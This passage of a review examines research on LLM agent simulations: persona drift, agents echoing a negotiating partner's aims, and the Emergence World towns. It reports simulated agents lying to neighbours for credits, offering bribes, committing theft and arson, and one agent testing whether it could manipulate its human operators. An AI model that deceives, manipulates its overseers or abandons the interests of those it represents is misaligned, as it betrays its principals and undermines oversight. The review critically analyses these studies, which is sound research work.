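The researchers had predicted that training would make ruthless characters kinder. In one run at the lowest rate of water loss, the seven ruthless characters together gained a net nine boundaries. The net gain fell to one when the researchers merged close paraphrases and counted only boundaries that protected other people.

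Early deaths distort the comparison further. In the first set of runs, three of the 25 characters survived at the lowest rate of water loss and none at the two higher rates. Nine characters changed their boundaries at the lowest rate, against four at each of the others. Fewer probably changed at the higher rates because characters died before they could reflect, not because scarcity made them steadier. Hale, a water trader, died before his first reflection in six of the nine runs. In another, he completed no trades, revised himself five times, and came to describe himself as "capable of self-deception".

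The second experiment varied the reflection threshold, with one run of 40 turns at each setting and a water loss of two units.

| Reflection threshold | Characters that revised themselves | Average turn of first revision | Survivors out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 | 12 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 | 17 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 | 10 |

To reach a total of 150 within 40 turns, a character has to survive and store an average of almost four points' worth of memories per turn. The table therefore mainly confirms that the threshold controls how often characters get the chance to revise themselves, and it shows that this technical setting can make the same cast look five times as changeable. The "average" in the last row is a single character. Ruthless characters gained two protective rules at 40, two at 80 and none at 150, but eight revisions among 75 characters are too few to show which way characters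 tend to drift.

Neither experiment shows whether the new rules affected how the characters behaved. The simulation logs every action, so researchers could check whether a character who renounced self-deception acted differently afterwards.

### What models predict and what their characters do

Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, compared models' stated beliefs with their conduct in role-play. They used the trust game, in which the first player has $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to return. The researchers asked three models (two sizes of Llama 3.1, and Gemma 2) which kinds of people would send more. The models then played 50 characters whose profiles listed attributes such as age, work status and openness to experience.

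For each attribute, the researchers compared the predicted ranking of groups with the ranking in the game using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The median over nine attributes ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the phrasing of the question. Explaining the game before asking did not improve the predictions. Some of the perfect scores mean little, because an attribute with only two values, such as being a US citizen or not, almost always scores either 1 or −1.

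A prediction could also have the right direction but the wrong size. All three models ranked the levels of openness correctly, but when asked for dollar amounts, they overstated by 54 to 56 percentage points the share of the variation in payments that openness would explain.

Mannekote and colleagues then wrote beliefs into the prompts. When they gave each model its own earlier predictions, the correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to almost zero for Gemma. When they slightly altered the predictions before supplying them, the correlation between the supplied beliefs and the play was 0.30 for the larger Llama model, −0.14 for the smaller one and 0.08 for Gemma. A researcher who writes into every prompt that older people are more generous therefore can't assume that the older characters will give more.

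The gap was present from the first move, so it isn't drift, but it does limit what interviews with characters can show, including those in Smallville. In a version with several rounds, the models forecast one character's payments to a partner who followed a fixed strategy, and their forecasts were generally less accurate the further ahead they reached. All three models date from 2024, and Mannekote and colleagues thought models trained to reason at length might be more consistent.

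### Long conversations and a missing prompt

Early work on drift measured how long a chatbot would keep following its standing instructions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had pairs of instructed chatbots talk to each other and found significant drift within eight rounds. They attributed the drift partly to attention decay. A model divides its attention among all the tokens it reads. If it did so evenly, a 200-token character prompt would receive half of the attention when the text was 400 tokens long and 5% at 4,000. Real attention is far from even, but the prompt's share can still shrink as a conversation grows.

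*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models and found more identity drift in the larger ones. Assigning a character did not reliably reduce it.

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models' answers to a personality questionnaire drifted away from the assigned character and towards the answers the same model gave with no character. The effect was strongest when the model had a task to complete as well as a character to play, as most agents in simulated towns do. The drift may not continue indefinitely. Dongre and colleagues (2025), whom *ContextEcho* cites, found that it levelled off in conversations of eight to ten turns.

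A software fault allowed a sharper test of what the character prompt contributes. In February 2026, a personal assistant called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered a greeting from its user by referring to Paul as somebody else. It had just received a series of heartbeats, automatic messages that tell an agent to check for tasks. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first suspected that the repetition had weakened the character. But the failure never recurred in 46 attempts with the character prompt in place, including a word-for-word replay of the incident. It had happened because the software sent Paul's character prompt only on the first turn of a session. Later turns still included the conversation history, in which the model had been speaking as Paul.

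Fraile Navarro then tested this directly. When the software sent the prompt on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. When it sent the prompt only once, 37 of 40 failed, and sessions with one heartbeat failed about as often as those with fifteen. When the history contained a conversation with a person, full of references to Paul's life, instead of heartbeats, the agent stayed in character as Paul without the prompt in all 20 sessions.

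In these tests, the agents' self-descriptions also did not always match their outward behaviour. When the user's message left out the name Paul, none of ten agents without the prompt showed any confusion, but when asked who was speaking, all ten said they were Claude. A researcher who read only the conversation before that question would have noticed nothing wrong. This evidence comes from one model and essentially one character, but anyone who judges a simulated character's stability from transcripts could miss the same problem.

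### Taking on the partner's role

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) describe a failure they call echoing, in which an agent abandons its assigned role and adopts its partner's language or aims. Suppose a customer agent is trying to book a hotel room cheaply and a hotel agent is trying to sell it at a high price. After several exchanges, the customer starts talking like the hotel and proposes a package, which the hotel accepts.

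One study ran more than 2,500 conversations about hotel rooms, cars, business supplies and medical consultations, using 22 configurations of models as customers. Each agent had a private objective and could see only the messages its partner sent. A language model then marked the first message in each completed conversation that didn't fit its sender's role. The model's judgments agreed with those of human reviewers on 91.1% of a sample of 150.

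In the three commercial settings, echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations in every setting, and GPT-5 in 2–10%. GPT-4o's rate varied much more between settings, from 58% in car sales to only 17% in supply negotiations. The two Llama 3.1 models had similar rates (11.5% for the smaller and 9.1% for the larger), which doesn't fit Choi and colleagues' finding that larger models drift more. Customers echoed more often than sellers.

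The problem left the customer with worse terms, but a count of finished deals would not have shown it, because 93% of all conversations ended in a deal.

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, which Shekkizhar and colleagues read as a sign that attention to the role decays. But conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so it usually began near the end, when one of the agents has to sum up the offer and confirm it. Either agent would sound like a hotel clerk while doing this. Researchers could separate the effect of length from that of the closing stage by lengthening the small talk before the bargaining starts.

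### Two copies of one model with nothing to do

When two copies of a model talk without a task or an assigned character, they have no role to abandon, so their conversation shows the model's own tendencies. Anthropic reported in 2025 that conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 tended to move from philosophy towards gratitude and spiritual language. It called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points.

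Other companies' models do the same. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge model assigned each dialogue to one of six phases, the last two being spiritual convergence and "symbolic compression". Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite entered these two phases less than halfway through their dialogues and stayed there. Some other dialogues never reached them. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models tested, which is a weakness of the method.

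The study also converted each message into an embedding and traced each dialogue's path through the embedding space. Dialogues between copies of the same model ended in similar places, with some overlap between models, and the two speakers in a dialogue followed similar paths. The clustering by model suggests that training helps determine where a dialogue ends. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a similar theory, in which a model with no human partner settles into the manner its training reinforced most.

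When all the characters in a simulated town run on the same model, their conversations are between copies of that model. Two idle neighbours may then come to sound alike because they share a model rather than because they are friends. The characters' prompts and errands should make this less likely.

### Companions over months

Some people talk to the same AI companion for months, as a friend or a romantic partner, so a change of character matters to them. *Best Friends, Not Forever* (Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) tested companions using 2,008 conversations, 27 characters and three ways of storing memories. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companions scored 44.4% for "trajectory accuracy", and that their recall of the user's state was close to chance with all three kinds of memory.

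Interviews in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describe how users experience such failures. Of the 16 young adults interviewed, 13 had experienced conflicts with their companions. One said that a system update could be "a devastating blow to the bond between us", and another confided less in his companion because of its memory failures. An update can replace the model, which researchers normally keep fixed during a run. If a simulation relied on a commercial service for several months, its model could also be replaced, even if nobody changed the prompts or the memory store.

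### Which explanation fits

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier explanations for persona drift, including declining attention to the prompt, a return to default habits, and sycophancy (a tendency to give people the responses they favour). In agents with a memory store, the stored records may also cause drift.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that drift depends on the subject of a conversation, so distance from the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. The title refers to a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, along which assistant-like behaviour differs from other characters. The researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each kind of subject. Models stayed in the assistant's range when they discussed programming or writing, but moved well away from it when a user worked through emotional problems or asked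 about AI self-awareness. The models had no system prompt, so decaying attention to one could not have caused the drift.

PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that in this research the user's latest message was a good predictor of the model's position on the axis but a poor predictor of how far it had just moved. This fits a model that responds to whatever it has just read better than one that wears down gradually, though attention decay may still add to drift in much longer conversations.

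Habits from training explain why characters drift towards the model's default answers and why Paul turned into Claude. The software's own system prompt may also have contributed to Paul's change, since about 27,000 characters of it remained after Paul's prompt was gone. Training habits don't as easily explain the drift in conversations about feelings and self-awareness, because the default assistant itself drifted in them. Training may have left the model with more than one habitual way of responding, each tied to different subjects.

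In echoing, a hotel customer who starts selling rooms may be imitating the clerk or returning to the chatbot habit of making helpful offers. The sellers' greater stability favours habit, but echoing was much rarer in the medical consultations, although doctors also serve people. An experiment could test the two explanations by pairing the customer with a character who is neither helpful nor commercial, such as a burglar. Imitation would make the customer act more like a burglar, while habit would make the customer offer the burglar a choice of rooms.

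The influence of memory is easier to isolate because researchers can edit the records and leave everything else unchanged. Behnam and colleagues changed only the label for earlier messages. When the prompt called them "memories" instead of "earlier messages", models brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even when the conversation gave them no reason to. Paul survived a long talk with a person, which is evidence that a history can also keep a character stable. The content of the records probably matters more than their number.

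### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most effective remedy for Paul was to put the character prompt back. It worked in all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it just before the user's message, and in all five where the prompt had been present, then absent, then restored. Correcting the agent in conversation worked much less well. Telling Paul that he was already talking to his user restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 sessions. In a follow-up, only one of 18 agents that had recovered this way still spoke as Paul when asked, against 17 of 17 that had kept the prompt throughout. (Fraile Navarro had revised the scoring after raters disagreed, but the original scoring gave a similar result, with none of 18 against 15 of 17.)

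Most simulated towns already send the character prompt at every turn. Shekkizhar and colleagues' agents had theirs throughout and echoed anyway, so the researchers tried several additions:

| Remedy for echoing | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell the customer that it represents only the customer's interests | Modest gains in some models; Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 64–73% |
| Use a model that reasons before answering | 32.8% echoed, against 37.7% without reasoning |
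| Have the model reason for longer | No difference (32.7% to 32.9%) |
| Remind the agent of its role every few turns | Disordered the conversation |
| Require the agent to state its role in every reply | 9% echoed |

The last remedy splits each reply into two fields, one for the agent's role and one for its message, and the program passes only the message to the partner. The model therefore states its role just before writing each message. The 9% rate isn't directly comparable with the others, because Shekkizhar and colleagues tested this remedy only on GPT and Claude models and left out Gemini, which had the worst results. Still, the remedy takes little effort, and a simulation could adopt it without changing its characters.

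Li and colleagues intervened inside the model to counteract attention decay, using a method called split-softmax. It compared favourably with two strong alternatives, but it needs access to the model's internal calculations, which commercial services don't usually give. Baltaji and colleagues (2024), cited in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that instructions encouraging agents to debate made their characters less stable.

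### When a character ought to change

A character can also be too stable. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) describes a simulation that compressed three years of a character's life. Old assumptions about the character's situation sometimes persisted after later events had made them outdated. Opportunities arose but were left pending. Other people kept offering advice but never became lasting parts of the character's life, and the character kept gathering information without choosing a direction. This character might have scored well on a test of how closely it resembled its original profile.

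Whether a change counts as a failure depends partly on the purpose of the simulation. A company would not want its purchasing agent to grow fond of a supplier, but a researcher simulating a friendship needs that kind of change. *AI YOU Town* (2026) observes that simulations of established characters mostly treat their traits as fixed, whereas simulations of particular individuals update the profile with new behaviour.

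An acceptable change should still have a cause in the character's life. Suppose Oskar starts the year lending flour to anyone who asks and ends it refusing everybody. If three neighbours never paid him back, a proud baker who hates debt might well react that way. The researcher can test this by rerunning the year several times with those debts repaid. If Oskar usually stops lending anyway, the unpaid debts did not cause the change, and the researcher should look at the model, the reflection prompt and whatever else stayed the same across the runs.

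## Simulated towns left to run for days or weeks

Rerunning Oskar's year with the debts repaid makes sense only if a researcher already suspects that the debts mattered. An open-ended town suits an earlier stage of research, when nobody knows what the residents will do. The residents have no set task or final score and choose among many possible actions. The world engine logs each action, and the researchers read the logs afterwards to learn whether the residents traded, passed laws or set fire to buildings. Smallville was a town of this kind, but it ran for only two days and gave its residents little to fight over.

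Such logs can reveal behaviour that no questionnaire would have covered, but it is much harder to identify causes from them, because by the second week thousands of earlier events could have contributed to any new one. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Adam Binksmith, a co-founder of the organisation that runs a group of agents called AI Village, compares his project to an ecosystem that an anthropologist might study. Emergence World, the town that Akkil and colleagues built, is closer to an experiment because they ran five copies that differed only in the model. Even there, it is often hard to tell what caused a particular crime.

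### A thousand agents in Minecraft

*Project Sid* (2024), a report from the company Altera, describes populations of 10 to more than 1,000 agents in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and build with them. The agents took on specialised roles, followed and changed shared rules, and passed on religious ideas.

Each agent's program ran ten modules at the same time, so that the agent could keep planning while it talked or fled danger. But the modules could contradict one another. If Bob asked Abby for a pickaxe, her talking module might answer "Sure thing!" while her action module sent her off exploring, and Bob might then try to mine with a pickaxe he didn't have. To address this, Altera used a central controller that made each major decision from a limited selection of information and sent that decision to the other modules, including the one that talked.

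The researchers removed some of the modules to find out what they contributed. In a test with 25 agents working alone, those with every module collected an average of 17 different kinds of item in half an hour. Those without the action-awareness module, which compares the result an agent expected with what happened, collected fewer. Individual totals ranged from under five items to between 30 and 40, partly because some agents happened to start in caves and others in areas rich in resources.

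The social-awareness module interprets how other characters treat the agent. In one test, a character called Lila sent an agent messages that turned from affectionate to annoyed and back again. The agent's impression of her followed these changes only when it had the module. In worlds of 50 agents that ran for more than four hours, or 12 game days, relationships stayed closer to neutral without the social modules. These agents evidently needed a separate step for judging others' feelings, but they ran on GPT-4o, and a stronger model might not need one.

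BBC Science Focus's *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* reports that the team later turned to office software, including an agent for Excel, after finding that its Minecraft agents were "too autonomous" for users.

### How residents of Emergence World stay alive

Akkil and colleagues work for Emergence AI, a company that develops AI agents for businesses. Their town has more than 40 places to visit, follows New York's time and weather, and gives residents access to news and the internet. The town as a whole has no goal, but its residents have four needs, each on a scale from 0 to 100: knowledge, self-care, influence and energy. Residents die if they lack energy, but not if they lack any of the other three.

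A resident's energy falls constantly, and the prompt includes a warning in capital letters that the resident will die if it reaches zero. To recharge, residents have to go home and spend credits, of which each starts with three. Every few days, they present their recent achievements at a landmark called Victory Arch and vote on who should be granted more credits. They can also give credits to one another or steal them. Surviving for 15 days therefore takes planning, because a resident who ignores the problem until its energy is nearly gone may have no credits left and no vote at which to win more.

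Residents make laws at the town hall, where a proposal passes if 70% of them support it. A separate language model acts as the administrator and carries out whatever they approve. Residents can vote to add an article to the constitution, add a tool, or create or remove a resident. Removal by vote is the only other way a resident can die.

Besides their three memory stores (events, diaries and relationships), residents have a list called the soul, where they can write convictions. The prompt ranks this list above everything else in it. Every prompt also includes the resident's relationships, under headings such as "Close Bonds" and "Tensions". Unlike Oskar's loan, a grudge can therefore appear in every prompt without a search.

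### Five towns with the same starting point

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Voting | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | Few proposals, high approval | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | Some proposals, no votes | 0 |
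| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 237 | Most votes of any town, about 55% in favour | 15 |

The crimes are punches, thefts and fires. The figures for the Claude and mixed towns come from the paper. The other three crime totals come from the company's blog, where Akkil and colleagues put the mixed town's crimes at 352 instead of 237. They don't explain the difference, but the blog's totals may use a broader definition of crime. The most active town in voting is the Claude town according to the blog, but the mixed town according to the paper.

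The Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) put the Grok town's crimes and its extinction in the same headline, but the crimes did not necessarily cause the extinction. The Gemini town had far more crimes and no deaths, and a punch can't kill a resident. Crime could still have contributed, since a thief takes up to ten of the victim's credits and a fire closes a building for four hours. But at least one resident of the Grok town, Mira, seems to have died through her own neglect. She had about 15 credits when she announced that her energy was at zero, and she never recharged.

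Neglect also explains the deaths in the GPT-5-mini town. According to the blog, everyone died within seven days because they failed to do what survival required. Only 23.5% of the buildings were visited by at least three residents, compared with 88.2% in the Claude town. The near absence of crime is poor evidence of good character because these residents did little of anything.

Akkil and colleagues define a town as collapsed when fewer than half of its original residents are still active. Three of the five towns meet this definition, but the researchers apply the label only to the Grok town. They class the GPT-5-mini town as "dysfunction without governance", which they define as having an intact population.

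The Claude residents passed twelve measures on their first day, including a tax on inactivity. Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85% as rubber-stamping, and the prompt asks residents not to vote for everything. But the counting rule probably inflates the apparent agreement. The proposer counts as a yes, so a proposal passes as soon as six other residents support it. The 332 votes average 5.7 per proposal, which suggests that voting usually ended at the sixth yes, before the last three residents had voted. The mixed town had the same rule and much more dissent, so the rule can't explain the whole difference between the towns.

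### Crime in the mixed town

The crime totals below add up the categories that Akkil and colleagues list separately.

| Character and role | Model | Part of what the prompt asks for | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora, resource strategist | Gemini | Control the flow of credits, build loyalty or destabilise rivals | 114 |
| Mira, behaviour analyst | Gemini | Run social experiments on other residents | 102 |
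| Blackbox, intelligence specialist | Grok | Turn information into leverage | 9 |
| Horizon, world explorer | GPT-5-mini | Test what is possible and publish it | 4 |
| Kade, risk researcher | Claude | Take risks that others avoid | 3 |
| Anchor, conflict mediator | Gemini | Create conflict when others agree too easily | 3 |
| Spark, innovation leader | GPT-5-mini | Recruit others into projects | 1 |
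| Anvil, capability architect | Grok | Redesign what residents can do | 1 |
| Genome, agent scientist | Grok | Experiment on itself and others | 0 |
| Lovely, community anchor | Claude | Preserve history and create traditions | 0 |

Flora and Mira committed 91% of the crimes. The exact figures are uncertain, because Kade's three crimes include an act of intimidation, which the paper's definition of crime excludes. The paper also attributes 28 fires to Flora in one passage and 56 in another, although its table lists only 55 for the whole town.

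Kade's conduct is the main evidence that the neighbours changed how Claude behaved. In the all-Claude town, Kade took 1,826 actions and committed no crimes. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home and burned the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora, listed the fires, and then stole from her twice. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, in which an agent's conduct comes to depend on the norms of those around it. They wrote on the blog that "Claude-based agents" had adopted coercive tactics, but the paper's figures show that only one of the two Claude agents did.

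Kade's record is weak evidence for drift. Three crimes in 4,122 actions is a rate of 0.07%, and at that rate Kade would have had about a one-in-four chance of committing none in the 1,826 actions in the other town. All three crimes came from a single quarrel, so even this calculation overstates the difference between the towns. Stronger evidence is that none of the ten Claude residents in the other town committed a crime in 15 days, but nobody burned down their homes. Retaliation seems a better description than drift, because a general habit of theft picked up from the neighbours would probably have led to other victims besides Flora.

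The Grok agents, by contrast, committed crimes less often in the mixed town (0.4% of their actions) than in the all-Grok town (4.6%). Akkil and colleagues attribute this to a law-abiding majority in the mixed town, but elsewhere they describe the Claude pair there as surrounded by a "high-violation majority". Two residents committed nearly all the crimes in the mixed town, so the majority was law-abiding.

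Grok's rate might also have fallen because it played different roles. It played only Blackbox, Anvil and Genome in the mixed town, whereas the 4.6% covers all ten roles in the all-Grok town. A fair comparison would use the rates for those three characters in both towns. Akkil and colleagues do compare one character, Kade, across the two towns. Kade's rate was 3.6% in the all-Grok town and 0.07% as a Claude agent in the mixed town, but both the model and the neighbours had changed.

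The model can't fully explain the differences within the mixed town, either. Flora, Mira and Anchor all ran on Gemini, but their crime rates were 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%. The gap between Flora and Anchor must come from something else, such as their roles, their histories or chance.

Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest in the paper that the residents may have developed some restraint. On the blog, they mention that seven residents died around the time crime levelled off. If the dead included the main offenders, their deaths are a simpler explanation.

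Akkil told Shaastra that a resident who receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. The logs alone can't show that one resident's behaviour causes another's, because residents in the same place at the same time may be reacting to the same event. Preregistered experiments have since tested more directly whether behaviour spreads.

### Mira's vote to remove herself

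The best-known event in Emergence World is Mira's death. Akkil and colleagues write on the blog that she cast the deciding vote for her own removal after governance and her relationships had broken down. In her diary, she called it "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". According to ThePrint, this happened in the mixed town, where Mira and Flora had declared each other romantic partners and set fire to the town hall, a pier and an office tower.

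The researchers had built many elements of this episode into the simulation. The prompt encourages residents to hug, kiss and flirt, "romantic partner" is one of 20 labels they can give a relationship, and a vote can remove a resident. Mira's role also helps to explain another episode on the blog, in which she tested whether her billboard posts could manipulate the human operators. Akkil and colleagues present this as an awareness of the simulation that they had not explicitly programmed, but they had told her to run social experiments and aim for a model of behaviour good enough to engineer specific outcomes.

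The prompt does not explain the vote itself as easily. It makes living and thriving part of every resident's ultimate goal, and nothing in Mira's role points towards suicide. Her diary may have pushed her towards it, since residents read their own diaries and a few bleak entries could lead to bleaker ones. The model might also have continued the story as a tragic romance, which is common in human fiction. On the role-play account described earlier, the character's death was no loss to the model.

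The researchers could restore the town to the hour before the vote and run it 20 times. If Mira nearly always voted for her own removal, they could delete her diary and repeat the runs, then restore the diary and have Claude play her. Without such reruns, nobody can tell whether her history made the vote likely or the model happened to produce a rare output.

### Lies checked against the credit ledger

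Unlike punches, lies don't have their own tool call in the log. To find them, Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 actions from the five towns, including speech, plans and diary entries, and flag possible deceptions. They then checked every flagged claim against the log and the credit ledger, which records each transfer.

| Town | Flagged | Confirmed deception | Declared experiments | False alarms | No way to check |
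|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the most common confirmed lie, a resident pleaded for credits by telling several neighbours that it had none and would soon shut down, while the ledger showed it had unspent credits. All 18 confirmed deceptions in the Claude town were of this kind. They count as playing a deceiver in the sense used earlier, because the prompt shows residents their own balance at every turn. The 11 declared experiments were part of two projects in which residents spread false claims to see how others would respond. The researchers left open whether these should count as violations.

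The town with no crimes therefore had the most confirmed deceptions, but this doesn't mean that its Claude residents lied most readily. The researchers counted the same plea to five neighbours as five deceptions, and the 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes. The Claude town also ran for 15 days with a full population, whereas everyone in the Grok town was dead within four days. In the mixed town, 10 of the 12 confirmed deceptions came from Gemini agents and none from Claude agents.

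The audit was essential because the classifier made serious mistakes. It flagged a resident for fabricating an accusation of theft and arson, although the log showed that both crimes had happened. It also mistook offers to buy votes for lies. It probably missed some real lies, since it was given only the first 300 characters of an action's details and may have been lenient towards the Gemini town, whose residents ran on a model from the same family as the classifier.

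Corrupt offers were far more common than completed deals. Residents of the Grok town offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two vote trades and no bribes. In one of those trades, the recipient returned the credits and said its vote was not for sale.

The ledger can show that a claim is false, but it can't always show that the speaker had reason to know that. The survivors in the mixed town proposed a new resident called Lux, and the administrator marked the proposal as implemented. Kade and Lovely published a letter welcoming Lux, who never appeared. Akkil and colleagues list the invention of Lux among their confirmed cases of misinformation, but a resident who had read the official record might have been repeating the administrator's error.

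Akkil and colleagues argue that a town's general outcome is visible within the first week and that early monitoring might predict it. This looks right for the Grok town, but the classifier flagged nothing in the Claude town for the first nine days, so a week of monitoring would have missed every deception it flagged there.

### What the Anchor profile explains

Anchor's title is "conflict mediator", but its released prompt begins "You manufacture productive conflict" and calls complacency the enemy. The prompt instructs Anchor to challenge people in public and lists physical confrontations among the ways to create conflict. A reader who knew only the title would expect Anchor to calm disputes, and would misread a punch as a departure from its instructions.

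In the Grok town, two characters used crime to pursue the aims their profiles gave them. Within hours of the start, Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor hit back with a promise to "punch the complacency out". About an hour later, Flora, whose role is to make the economy punish inactivity, threatened Anchor over unpaid taxes and then stole Anchor's credits.

In the Claude town, where residents had the same profiles, Anchor proposed requiring all public research claims to be testable, and Flora proposed the tax on inactivity. Both measures passed. An instruction to create conflict was therefore not enough to produce crime. The mixed town also supports this, since Anchor ran on Gemini there and committed only three crimes.

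The profile still matters, because it can give a violence-prone model a reason to act violently. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) rebuilt the town with Grok agents and found that one character, driven by its prompt, committed most of the crimes.

Profiles shaped constructive behaviour too. On the twelfth day in the mixed town, Lovely published a statistical analysis of aggression and scientific output, cited earlier work by Kade, and made four predictions with probabilities. She also laid 47 bricks for a monument to the dead. The residents chose the details, but much of the direction came from Akkil and colleagues, who call the pair's work a self-organised research programme. In their prompts, the researchers asked Kade for published results and bets on predictions, asked Lovely to preserve the town's history, and described science to all residents as the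 richest calling in the town.

### Named crimes and missing punishments

The model can choose to punch, steal or commit arson because each is a tool with a name and a description. The description of arson calls it an extreme crime and adds, "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". This wording discourages arson in general but also gives three motives for it, and the phrase "your character" suggests a role-playing game. Akkil and colleagues say they included these tools to create moral dilemmas. The fires therefore show how often models chose a crime that the software offered them, which may differ from how often they would come up with one unprompted.

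There was almost no punishment for crime. Residents could report crimes at the police station, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that the reports had no effect. One of the research questions on the project's page is whether agents can follow and enforce their own laws without an outside authority, so Akkil and colleagues left enforcement out deliberately. Residents could impose sanctions by vote, but only with 70% support. A successful theft, meanwhile, could bring in ten credits, more than three times what each resident started with.

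Residents of the Claude town may have been following the labels on their tools more than any general concern for their neighbours. The prompt and the tool descriptions mark assault, theft and arson as crimes. The residents avoided every act labelled as a crime but told lies, which were not labelled this way. Akkil and colleagues say that they also prohibited deception, but neither the warnings they reproduce from the prompt nor the five original articles of the constitution explicitly ban lying. Removing the word "illegal" from the description of theft, and changing nothing else, would test whether the labels made the difference.

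### One run and four inexpensive models

Akkil and colleagues ran each version of the town several times but published the results of only one run for each. They say the general outcome was consistent across runs while the numbers varied. They don't report by how much, so a reader can't tell whether another mixed town would have had 200 crimes or 400, or whether Kade would have stolen anything. Hyland-Wood and colleagues argue that studies of agent societies need several runs per condition.

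The researchers also chose the models for their low cost, since 15 days of continuous activity with more than 120 tools is expensive. Three of them were "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions, and the Grok version doesn't reason before it answers. Claude Sonnet was not Anthropic's smallest model, so the comparison may have favoured Claude. This seems most likely to have affected the early deaths, because recharging on time requires planning. A stronger GPT or Grok model might have kept its residents alive, with unknown effects on crime.

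Akkil and colleagues say that their results are not a ranking of models and do not establish what caused the differences. These warnings were not widely repeated, and Angelo's headline called Claude "the safest".

The researchers also believe that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct traits, according to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. Time may have mattered for Kade, whose crimes came on the tenth day, but it can't explain the Grok town, where five residents had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

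### Runs that would separate the causes

The comparison between the four single-model towns is good evidence that the model matters, provided that the unpublished runs were as similar as Akkil and colleagues say. But neighbours in those towns may have amplified small differences between the models, and in the mixed town each character had only one model, so the effects of role and model remain tangled together. Further runs could separate them:

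| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Rotate the four models among the characters over several mixed towns | High crime rates follow Gemini from character to character |
| Character prompt | Remove the references to rivals and physical confrontation from Flora's and Anchor's roles | Crime falls in the Grok and Gemini towns |
| Memory | Restart the mixed town on the tenth day without Kade's records of the fires | Kade no longer steals from Flora |
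| Population | Place one Claude resident among nine Gemini residents | That resident commits more crimes than in the all-Claude town |
| Rules | Make a confirmed police report lead to a fine | Thefts fall while the models and prompts stay the same |

Each change would need repeated runs, and the effects of separate changes might not simply add together. Anchor's instruction to create conflict apparently had very different effects on Grok and Claude, so the amount of crime the prompt causes may depend on the model.

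According to the project's page, a second season will again have four single-model towns and one mixed town, but with larger models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 Reasoning. Using larger models should help to show whether weak planning caused the early deaths. But if Akkil and colleagues keep the same model family for each character in the mixed town, Flora will still be a Gemini agent, and it will be no easier to explain why she set fires.

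## Controlled experiments on cooperation, conventions and the spread of behaviour

Small repeated games can separate causes that are hard to tell apart in a simulated town. Researchers give the agents a few possible moves, decide in advance what to measure, change one factor and run the game many times.

Suppose a researcher suspects that remembering old quarrels makes one agent, Oskar, less willing to repay another, Ruth. The researcher can test this with a game in which two agents lend and repay for hundreds of rounds. The agents see the last two rounds in one condition and the last 80 in another. If nothing else differs, any consistent difference in repayment must come from how much of the past they could see. However, the result may apply only to that game, and models may recognise a classic game from their training text.

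### How a population settles on a name

In a naming game, players score by choosing the same name as their partner, whichever name it is. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with populations of 24 agents, usually with ten letters as the possible names. All the agents in a population used the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama. At each step, the program picked two agents at random and prompted each for a letter. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50.

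Each agent receives a prompt with the rules, its last five rounds and the question of which letter "Player 1" should pick. The prompt gives the agent no character and describes a game between two players, without mentioning a wider population or a change of partner. Every population still settled on a single letter, and populations of three of the four models did so within 15 population-wide rounds.

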